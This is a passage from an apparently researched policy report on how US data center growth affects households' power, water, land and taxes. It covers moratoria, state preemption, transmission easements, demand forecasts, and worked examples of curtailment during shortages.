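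In Janesville, Wisconsin, a measure on the November ballot would require voter approval for any project costing more than $450 million on parts of a former General Motors site, according to Ballotpedia (2026). The council was considering an $8 billion data center there. For two years after voters pass such an ordinance, Wisconsin law bars the council from repealing or amending it without their approval. California gives voter-passed measures stronger protection. In Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, voters passed a data center ban that "future city councils cannot overturn," according to a supporter quoted by Governing.

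Even a binding measure can't override state law, and it may not stop a developer that already has vested rights. It can also be a clumsy way to plan a town, because a council that later wants to allow a small data center for the local hospital may have to hold another election.

### Moratoria and states that overrule towns

A moratorium is a temporary halt on applications or permits, usually to give a government time to write better rules. A county's power to impose one depends first on state law. Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which local governments have only the powers the state has given them. Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026) reports that Loudoun's county attorney, Leo Rogers, told the board that moratoria are illegal there except in narrow circumstances, such as a water crisis. He also warned that a pause probably couldn't cover applications that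 staff approve without a board vote.

Loudoun's November pause could therefore face a legal challenge. The county might argue that it is only delaying decisions while it finishes its standards, but a longer delay would be harder to distinguish from a ban.

Maryland counties have more freedom because the state grants them home rule, which lets them make many local laws without state approval. Prince George's County adopted a two-year moratorium in July 2026. Montgomery County approved an 18-month halt on data centers of 25 MW or more, S&P Global (2026) reports. In Wisconsin, Dane County also stopped issuing data center permits for 18 months, but only in unincorporated areas, according to WisPolitics (2026). Developers could still apply in the county's cities and villages.

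Under the US Constitution, a government that takes private property has to pay for it, which limits how far it can restrict building. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building freeze at Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, but it left courts free to examine the facts of each case. A moratorium with a clear reason and an end date is much easier to defend than one a county keeps renewing.

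States can also take the decision away from towns, which is called preemption. West Virginia did so in 2025 with HB 2014, which stops counties and cities from using zoning or noise rules to block data centers certified by the state. Under the law, the host county gets 30% of the property tax from those data centers, and the rest goes elsewhere.

Maine's legislature passed a statewide data center moratorium until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, although she agreed that a moratorium would be "appropriate" given what large data centers had done in other states, MultiState reports. The moratorium would have stopped developers from moving to the next town, but it would also have kept data centers out of towns that wanted them.

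### Tax revenue, the main argument for approval

County officials estimated that the Digital Gateway would bring in $400 million a year in taxes, according to The Washington Times (2025). Prince William County has roughly 160,000 households, so that would have been about $2,500 a year for each. The county could have used the money to pay teachers or lower the tax on homes.

Data centers are especially attractive to local governments because they pay a lot of tax and need few services. Unlike a new subdivision, they don't bring children who need schools. This gives a county a financial reason to prefer data centers to housing, even when residents need homes more. In 2024 Virginia's legislative auditors found that the industry provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in five localities with established data center industries.

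The revenue can fall quickly because much of it comes from a tax on computers, which lose value fast. If a county taxes $1 billion of servers at 4%, it gets $40 million. If the servers lose half their value and the owner doesn't replace them, the county gets $20 million. A county that has hired teachers with the first year's money then has to raise other taxes or cut spending.

The state may also lose money while the county gains it. Potomac Local puts the cost of Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers at nearly $2 billion a year. CBPP, a research institute that studies budgets and poverty, finds that Texas and Virginia each lose more than $1 billion a year to such subsidies and that at least 14 states don't disclose the cost. Lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict these tax breaks, but only eight states passed any, and only Maine repealed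 the tax breaks completely.

A fair estimate would subtract the state's loss and any local costs, such as roads or water pipes, from the county's gain. It would also account for whether the data center would have come without the tax break. If so, the exemption cost the state money and produced no added benefit.

### Taking land for power lines

A data center can also affect land its owner never buys. A transmission line needs an easement, a permanent right to use a strip of someone else's property. The landowner can usually still farm the strip but can't build a house on it. If the landowner refuses to sell the easement, the power company can often use eminent domain, the legal power to take property for public use in return for compensation.

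The Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project is a plan by the New Jersey company PSEG for a 500-kilovolt power line that would run about 67 miles through Baltimore, Carroll and Frederick counties. Central Pines Regional Council, a North Carolina planning body that studied Loudoun's power lines, says easements are typically 100 to 180 feet wide. At that width, the Piedmont line would need roughly 800 to 1,500 acres of easements.

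PJM chose the project to keep the grid reliable as demand grows and old power plants close. Many landowners see it as a power line across Maryland farms to supply data centers in Virginia. Both descriptions can be true, because a shortage caused by those data centers could affect Maryland homes too.

PSEG sued when landowners refused to let surveyors onto their property, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed the surveys. County governments can object, but the Maryland Public Service Commission decides whether the company can build. That year, the commission scheduled its decision for early 2027.

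Using an existing route can still require new takings. In a letter to PJM about another line in the same round of projects, Ghiorzi (2024) wrote that the utility FirstEnergy would have to widen its corridor onto properties the project had not previously affected.

Even with compensation, a transmission line can leave people worse off. A family whose field the line crosses gets paid for the easement and sometimes for the lower value of the rest of its land. A family across the road may get nothing, even if it can see the towers from its house. Burying the line would help both families, but it costs several times as much as building it overhead, and other electricity customers would probably have to pay for it.

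Local governments have more control over substations. Northern Virginia used to treat them as routine, but Fairfax County now requires larger setbacks and better screening, according to Venable's *Powering Data Center Growth* (2026). These rules protect the nearest homes, but they could delay power for new housing if they also apply to the ordinary substations that neighborhoods need.

### Do data centers push out housing?

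Data center companies can outbid homebuilders for land. Suppose a builder can fit 10 townhouses on an acre and spend $150,000 on land for each, or $1.5 million an acre. If a data center company offers $3 million for the same acre, the builder would have to spend another $150,000 per home to match it. The builder will probably look elsewhere, perhaps an hour farther from people's jobs.

Data centers can displace housing only where the owner could get approval for either use. The land for the Digital Gateway was in a rural area where the county generally allowed one house per 10 acres, so the 1,760 acres had room for about 176 homes. If the county had allowed eight townhouses an acre, the same land could have held about 14,000. Anyone who claims that data centers displaced housing has to show which density was realistic.

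Some evidence suggests that data center plans raise land values. Data Center Dynamics' *Prince William landowners sue county over increased tax* describes 20 owners in the Digital Gateway corridor who sued over higher tax bills after the county planned data centers there. Owners could profit greatly by selling, but those who wanted to stay had to pay more tax on the same house. This is only one case, though, and a tax assessment only estimates what a buyer would pay.

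Data centers are also sometimes proposed on land where people live. The Dulles South project would have covered 1,940 acres of homes and small farms, according to *Two stunning defeats shake Virginia's data center capital* (Wittenberg, 2026). WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* reports that the site included about 252 parcels. Most of the owners would presumably have sold willingly and for a good price, so the project would have caused a loss of housing more than a series of evictions. Tenants, however, would have had to leave without sharing in the profit.

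The evidence on whether data centers lower the value of nearby houses is mixed. Keith Waters and Terry Clower of George Mason University studied 2023 home sales in Northern Virginia and found no sign that being near a data center lowered prices. But data centers there cluster in places that are expensive for other reasons, such as good jobs and schools. The few houses next to noisy turbines can also lose a lot of value without changing the average much.

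There is fairly good evidence that data centers can raise the price of suitable land, but weak evidence that they have made housing more expensive across a whole county. To test for a countywide effect, researchers would have to compare similar places with and without data centers and account for zoning, jobs and interest rates. In Northern Virginia, limits on apartments and townhouses probably affect most families' rent more than data centers do. Data centers could still have a large effect on housing costs near a train station or in a small town with few serviced lots.

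### When one town refuses and the next accepts

Suppose County A refuses a 500 MW data center and County B, 30 miles away, accepts it. County B gets the tax revenue, the noise and the generators. Families in County A avoid the noise and generators, but if both counties are in the same part of PJM's grid, they still face the same higher capacity price. A new transmission line to County B might also cross their land.

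If a developer that is refused a site moves to Texas, PJM's customers benefit, but households in Texas take on the additional demand. A refusal reduces total demand only if the company builds a smaller data center or none at all. Wittenberg reports that activists in Virginia fear a game of "whack-a-mole" as developers keep looking for sites near the region's fiber-optic cables. A developer can also get around a city's refusal by moving just outside its borders, as Project Blue did near Tucson.

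The places most likely to accept a rejected project are those that need the money. A wealthy county can afford to turn down $40 million a year and hire experts to study noise, while a poor town may have one planner and a school that needs a new roof. CBPP says the communities that host data centers are disproportionately communities of color. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, argued against bans in comments to Governing, saying they send jobs and tax revenue to neighboring areas.

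States could reduce this competition by setting minimum rules for noise, setbacks and generators in every town. Local governments could set stricter rules, but developers couldn't avoid the minimum by moving to another county.

Local governments could also share the tax revenue from data centers. Since the 1970s, communities around Minneapolis and St. Paul have put 40% of the growth in their commercial and industrial tax base into a regional pool. If a data center there added $100 million of taxable value, $40 million of it would go into the pool. A town would then have less reason to accept a bad site for the money, and neighboring towns that share the traffic and power lines would get some of the revenue. But the host town would have less money to address the data center's effects on the people living closest to it.

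## Testing the rules against larger demand

Most priority rules deal with one site, one drought or one hot evening at a time. Forecasters expect data centers to at least double their electricity use between 2024 and 2030, so a rule that protects households now may not protect them then.

### Five questions to ask about any rule

1. **What triggers it?** A trigger that anyone can measure is more dependable than an official's judgment. ISO New England's proposed price limit would start cuts automatically, while a federal emergency order depends on the energy secretary acting in time.
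2. **Whom does it cover?** Many rules exempt older sites or small ones. The shutdown duty in Texas applies only to data centers that connect at high voltage after 2025.
3. **Who enforces it, and how?** A utility with its own breaker can make a data center stop drawing power. A city that can only add a surcharge has to hope the company minds paying it.
4. **Who can override it?** FERC rejected PJM's plan to curtail new data centers first. In Texas, the governor's audit held up 17 large sites that needed only permission to switch on.
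5. **Does it still work if demand doubles?** A rule with a fixed budget usually doesn't. At the highest price, the $54 million that Texas proposed for paid reductions would cover a 6 GW shortage for 1 hour and 48 minutes, but a 16 GW shortage for only about 40 minutes.

People tend to overlook the power to override the rules until somebody uses it. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports a warning from the energy research firm BloombergNEF that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion. A later governor could put the same pressure on regulators to connect data centers faster, which is a risk for residents who liked the pause.

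### How much demand forecasters expect

Smith and colleagues expect US data centers to use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, up from 192 TWh in 2024. Their range runs from 521 to 843 TWh. Much of the uncertainty is about how heavily AI servers will be used. If the servers that answer users' requests are busy 30% of the time instead of 20%, and draw more power when idle, the total rises to 782 TWh. If AI chips last four years instead of five, the total falls to 590 TWh.

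Other forecasts vary even more. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, a range 60% higher than the institute's previous one. The International Energy Agency's forecast from early 2025 was about 430 TWh, while S&P Global Energy's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* forecasts 728 TWh. S&P also estimates that data centers used 366 TWh in 2025, so the forecasters probably disagree about what to count today as well as about future demand.

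Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) compares the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts to the combined electricity demand of California and Florida. It attributes part of the gap to method, because some analysts add up connection requests and overestimate demand, while others count shipments of computer hardware.

Forecasts of computing's electricity use have often been much too high. According to a NASEO presentation, a 1999 Forbes article predicted that the digital economy would use half of the country's electricity within a decade, but data centers used about 2% in 2010. A 2020 study described by UC Santa Barbara found that later projections were also too high, because analysts had not expected companies to run so many programs on each server or to move so much work to efficient cloud data centers. Jonathan Koomey, who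 co-wrote the study, still warns regulators against overestimating computing's energy use, and in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (2026) he advises them to check the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth.

The most recent forecasts were too low overall. Utility Dive reports that the United States had more than 47 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025, 16% more than BloombergNEF had forecast. Texas had 8.9 GW instead of the expected 7.4 GW. PJM (2026) checked its own forecast and found that large loads drew about 8,170 MW at their July 2025 peak, compared with a forecast of about 7,740 MW. The Dominion zone in Virginia exceeded its forecast by nearly 600 MW, while some other zones fell short of theirs.

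These one-year errors were fairly modest, at about 6% in PJM, 16% nationally and 20% in Texas. Long-range forecasts are much less stable. NERC's forecast of ten-year growth in summer peak demand rose from 55 GW in 2022 to 80 GW in 2023, 132 GW in 2024 and 224 GW in 2025, according to a summary of NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*. A regulator who writes a rule for a single forecast will probably have to rewrite it, so rules that work across the range of forecasts make more sense.

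### What fell in 2026

The fall in AI investment in 2026 was mainly a fall in share prices and lenders' confidence, while spending kept rising. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They lowered the upper end of their combined spending plans for the year from $745 billion to $740 billion. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that nine large cloud companies will spend 60% more in 2027 than in 2026.

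Smaller companies were in more trouble. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 23.6% in one week in October, and some data center companies' bonds traded at distressed prices. Developers had delayed, withdrawn or failed to get approval for at least 47 large US projects that year, according to a Financial Times report summarized by 정 (2026) in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*. After the November elections, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned data centers faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*).

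That number is larger than the total of 148 GW in grid connections that Smith and colleagues expect US data centers to need in 2030. Forecasts would not necessarily fall if much of that capacity were never built, because forecasters already assume that developers will abandon many projects. EPRI's low scenario, for example, includes most projects under construction but only a quarter of those in advanced planning, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. A slowdown is possible, but the evidence so far points more to a drop in the number of companies building data centers than in the number of data centers.

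### The outage example with twice as many data centers

In the earlier outage example, supply was 94 GW and demand was 100 GW, including 10 GW from data centers. When the grid operator could cut off 3 GW of data centers before anyone else, about 495,000 homes lost power.

If data center demand grows to 20 GW while supply and all other demand stay the same, the shortage rises from 6 GW to 16 GW. The result then depends on how much of the new demand is curtailable, which here means that the operator can cut it off before cutting power to neighborhoods.

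If half of the growth is curtailable, the operator can cut 8 GW of data centers, including the original 3 GW. That leaves a shortage of 8 GW for the remaining users, who draw 102 GW. Households lose 40 × 8/102, or about 3.14 GW, which is enough for 1.25 million homes.

| How much of the 10 GW of growth is curtailable | Total the operator can cut first | Shortage left for everyone else | Homes dark at one time |
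|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 13 GW | 3 GW | About 495,000 |
| Half | 8 GW | 8 GW | About 1.25 million |
| None | 3 GW | 13 GW | About 1.9 million |

Households keep their power only while the shortage is smaller than the load the operator can cut. A rule that covers every new data center keeps growth from making blackouts worse, but 495,000 homes still lose power because older data centers are exempt. To protect every home, the operator would need to be able to cut another 3 GW from older sites, or the region would need 3 GW more supply.

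Larger demand also makes it more dangerous when data centers fail to shut down as ordered. In the original example, 653,000 homes lost power if a third of the curtailable data centers failed to shut down. With 13 GW of curtailable data centers, the same failure rate leaves about 1.16 million homes without power. If the industry doubles, it therefore needs better switches and more testing.

The Texas shutdown duty does not require data centers to be cut before other users. If data centers used 20 GW and all of them shared the shortage equally with other users, about 2.3 million homes would lose power, compared with 960,000 when data centers used 10 GW.

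This matters most in PJM. Modo Energy calculates that large loads will add 35.1 GW to PJM's forecast between 2026 and 2031, slightly more than the total growth of 34.6 GW, because demand from other customers is shrinking. After FERC's October decision, PJM has no standing rule that makes this new load curtailable.

A region that stays short of power will have shortages more often. A company that accepted 85 hours of power cuts a year may object when the total reaches 300, and by then it will have a large, working data center and many customers to support its case for an exemption. Regulators should use the original contract to specify what happens if the number of hours rises.

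### Water rules and zoning votes

The same five questions show different weaknesses in the rules for water and land.

| Rule | Trigger | Whom it covers | Who enforces it | Who can override it | If data center demand doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus Christi's drought plan | Low reservoirs or a forecast shortage | All customers, but industrial processes only in an emergency | The city, mostly through surcharges | City council | Equal percentage cuts leave homes with less |
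| Prior appropriation | A river too low for every right | Holders of water rights, newest cut first | State officials and courts | Courts; a company can also buy an older right with state approval | New rights still come last, but companies have more reason to buy farms' rights |
| Arizona's 100-year rule | A new subdivision in a managed area | Homebuilders, not data centers | State water agency | Legislature | Homebuilders have to find water in an aquifer that is falling faster |
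| Special exception | An application to build | New sites, except those with vested rights | County board | Courts and the legislature | The board still votes on one site at a time |

In the earlier drought example, household demand was 6 million gallons a day, including 4 million for indoor use, and a large plant's demand was 4 million. The drought cut the supply to 7.5 million. If the plant is a data center whose demand doubles to 8 million, the households' share changes greatly under some rules and not at all under one.

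| Rule | Homes get when the plant wants 4 million gallons | Homes get when it wants 8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone cuts by the same percentage | 4.5 million | 3.2 million |
| Indoor use comes first, and users share the rest | 5.2 million | 4.7 million |
| Industry cuts first | 6.0 million | 6.0 million |
| The plant has a contract for all it wants | 3.5 million | None |

No town would let its homes run dry to honor a contract, but it might have to pay damages for breaking it. The equal percentage cut is the more likely danger, because it leaves homes without enough water for indoor use once the data center's demand doubles. A town that expects growth is safer putting indoor use first.

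A zoning board that considers each site separately may never look at total demand. If ten counties each approve a 100 MW data center, each project may seem manageable, but the regional grid has to supply another 1,000 MW. A cap on total megawatts in a town is one of the few zoning rules that still limit demand when more developers apply, though the next town may not have one.

### Building a power plant to avoid the queue

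A developer that can't wait for a grid connection can generate its own electricity. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, identified 59 US data centers with plans for about 90 GW of on-site power, more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity. Thomas estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or roughly $1,100 to $1,400 per megawatt-hour. At that rate, waiting three years costs far more in lost revenue than running an inefficient generator. SemiAnalysis notes that on-site power often costs much more than grid power, but developers are mostly paying to start operating sooner.

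Only about 2 GW was operating by mid-2026, and 60% of the planned capacity had only been announced or was in early planning. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) put the capacity under construction in March at around 7.5 GW, mostly in the US, but Thomas, who checked satellite images, found only about 1 GW. Thomas expects a total of 5 to 13 GW to be running by the end of 2027.

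Equipment makers' order books suggest more. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, track 75 GW of binding orders. An order is better evidence than a press release, but a project with equipment on order may still lack a gas pipeline or an air permit. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes a Stargate data center in New Mexico that was set back when the state blocked a pipeline for its 2.45 GW plant, and a New Jersey developer that was struggling to get an air permit for 400 MW.

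A data center that never connects to the grid can't take power from households in a shortage, but it can still raise their bills by competing for gas. If on-site plants burn 9 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas for each megawatt-hour, 10 GW running constantly would use about 2.1 billion cubic feet a day, or a little over 2% of US gas consumption. All 90 GW would use about a fifth.

Nobody can say precisely how much that would raise the price, because producers would also drill more wells. If gas cost $1 more per million Btu, a home that uses 60 million Btu a year for heating would pay $60 more. If power plants that burn 7 million Btu per megawatt-hour set the price of electricity all year, a home with EPRI's average draw of 1.25 kW would also pay about $77 more for power.

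On-site plants also compete with utilities for equipment. Gas turbine makers' order books are full for three years, according to Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026). Data center developers have turned to ship engines, aircraft-type turbines and generators on truck trailers. That leaves utilities some of the large turbines they prefer, but the substitutes often burn more gas for the same amount of electricity.

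Neighbors also breathe exhaust from on-site gas turbines. The AI company xAI has nearly 60 turbines at two sites near Memphis, and some people live a few hundred feet from those at the Vantage data center in Virginia. These turbines run day and night, unlike backup generators, which run for a few hours in an emergency. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) estimates that building and operating every announced on-site gas plant in the US would add emissions equal to 10% of the US power sector's 2025 emissions.

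Many developers call on-site gas a temporary measure until the grid is ready. BloombergNEF warns that they may find it cheaper to keep the plants running for years afterward. On-site plants can also help a developer get ahead of other applicants, as Vantage did when Loudoun County approved a substation partly to get rid of the company's turbines. If other officials make similar deals, developers will learn that they can shorten the wait for grid power by building a noisy power plant.

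### Whether new supply will solve the problem

Household advocates often assume that the amount of power is fixed, as in the outage example. The industry's strongest reply is that high demand pays for new plants, and some evidence supports this. Rystad Energy reports that the cost of battery storage has halved in five years and that transformer makers are expanding quickly. It also expects more than half of the announced data center power pipeline not to materialize by 2035, so the country may need less new supply than developers' plans suggest. Grid Strategies' *A Preliminary Review of Seasonal Capacity Supply* points to many projects already in development that could relieve the regions where supply is tightest.

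The difficulty is timing, because the US has never connected more than 7.1 GW of data center capacity to the grid in one year. If it keeps up that pace, it will still be 19 GW short in 2035, even with on-site gas, according to Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026). Robb (2026) testified for NERC in March that 13 of the 23 areas it assesses could have too little supply at some point in the next decade. Most of the new resources due in the next five years are batteries and solar, which can help a lot on a summer evening but much less in a long winter freeze.

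Supply also has to grow faster than demand that can't be interrupted. In the outage example, 10 GW of new plants would only match the 10 GW of new data centers and leave the original 6 GW shortage. New supply may well solve the problem by the late 2030s, but a curtailment rule is still needed until then, and it would impose little burden if shortages never came.

### Whether data centers can pay for a better grid

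Large technology companies can afford to help. If a new gas plant costs $2.5 million per megawatt, an AI data center that earns $11 million per megawatt a year could cover the cost with less than three months' revenue. The studies of electricity rates found that data centers can also lower other customers' bills when the grid has spare capacity.

But data centers that can afford to pay don't necessarily have to, and a factory that has sold its production through 2028 can't supply an extra turbine at any price. A rich data center can outbid a utility for a turbine and get power sooner, but the utility's other customers then wait longer.

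Trouble in financial markets also puts households at risk, because they are safest when the company that caused an investment is still around to pay for it in 12 years. Google probably will be, but a company whose bonds trade at distressed prices may not be. A utility that accepted weak collateral during the boom can't easily ask for more once the company is in trouble. Regulators should therefore test rules about who pays against demand halving as well as doubling.

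### Data centers that households depend on

A family may need a data center to call a doctor, get paid or receive a flood warning. Keeping someone's air conditioner on by cutting off a site that runs these services could do more harm than good. Other computing also drives some of the growth. Tom's Hardware reports that AI will use nearly half of the data center capacity that BloombergNEF projects.

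This is a good reason to exempt some services, but not the whole industry. Suppose a rule lets the operator cut all data centers first, except those that run essential services. In the doubled example, with 20 GW of data centers and a 16 GW shortage, exempting 2 GW would leave 18 GW that the operator could cut, so no home would lose power. If companies persuaded regulators that half of the data centers were essential, the operator could cut only 10 GW, and 960,000 homes would lose power.

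Regulators could keep the list short by exempting particular services instead of buildings. A company would have to name the service, show how much power it needs and explain why another site or a backup generator couldn't keep it running. A 300 MW campus that handles emergency calls on 2 MW of servers would then keep only 2 MW. The campus would need separate circuits for those servers, which are much easier to arrange before construction than afterward.

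A family that loses electricity usually loses its home internet too. In a short outage, it may be better able to reach its doctor if the home keeps its power and the data center switches to backup.

### Nobody weighs power, water and land together

Suppose a developer plans a 100 MW data center with evaporative cooling. The water utility is short of capacity and refuses to supply it, so the developer changes to dry cooling, which needs more electricity on hot afternoons. The electric utility then plans a larger connection and perhaps a new line. The county board has already approved the site based on its height, noise and tax revenue. All three bodies may have followed their rules and made a sensible decision, yet the region may have used scarce electricity to save water it could have spared.

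Developers have a strong incentive to shift the burden to whichever resource has the weakest rules. Strict water rules can increase demand for power, and a long wait for power can lead developers to install gas turbines next to houses. Households use all three resources, so they may gain from one decision and lose more from the next.

Some countries choose among projects more deliberately. BloombergNEF reports that data centers in Singapore must meet national strategic objectives to get a grid connection, while Spain ranks applications by sustainability criteria and Germany's grid operators give more weight to how ready a project is. These criteria still mostly decide access to the grid, so a project could rank first for power even if it would harm the local aquifer.

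Putting one agency in charge of power, water and land would make comparisons easier, but companies would then have only one agency to lobby, and a government would have only one decision to override. The present system at least gives residents several chances to stop a bad project. Tucson's council, for example, could refuse to annex Project Blue without waiting for the electric utility to agree.

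A more modest reform would let all three bodies keep their current decisions but require the developer to give them the same figures before any of them votes. The filing would show the site's highest hourly power use and highest daily water use under each cooling design, along with its plans for on-site generation. Each approval could also depend on the others, so a county's permit would lapse if the water utility refused service or the developer switched to gas turbines. The electric utility would then know in advance that saving a million gallons of water on a hot day might require it to supply another 40 MW, and the county could ask before voting whether the region was shorter of water or power.
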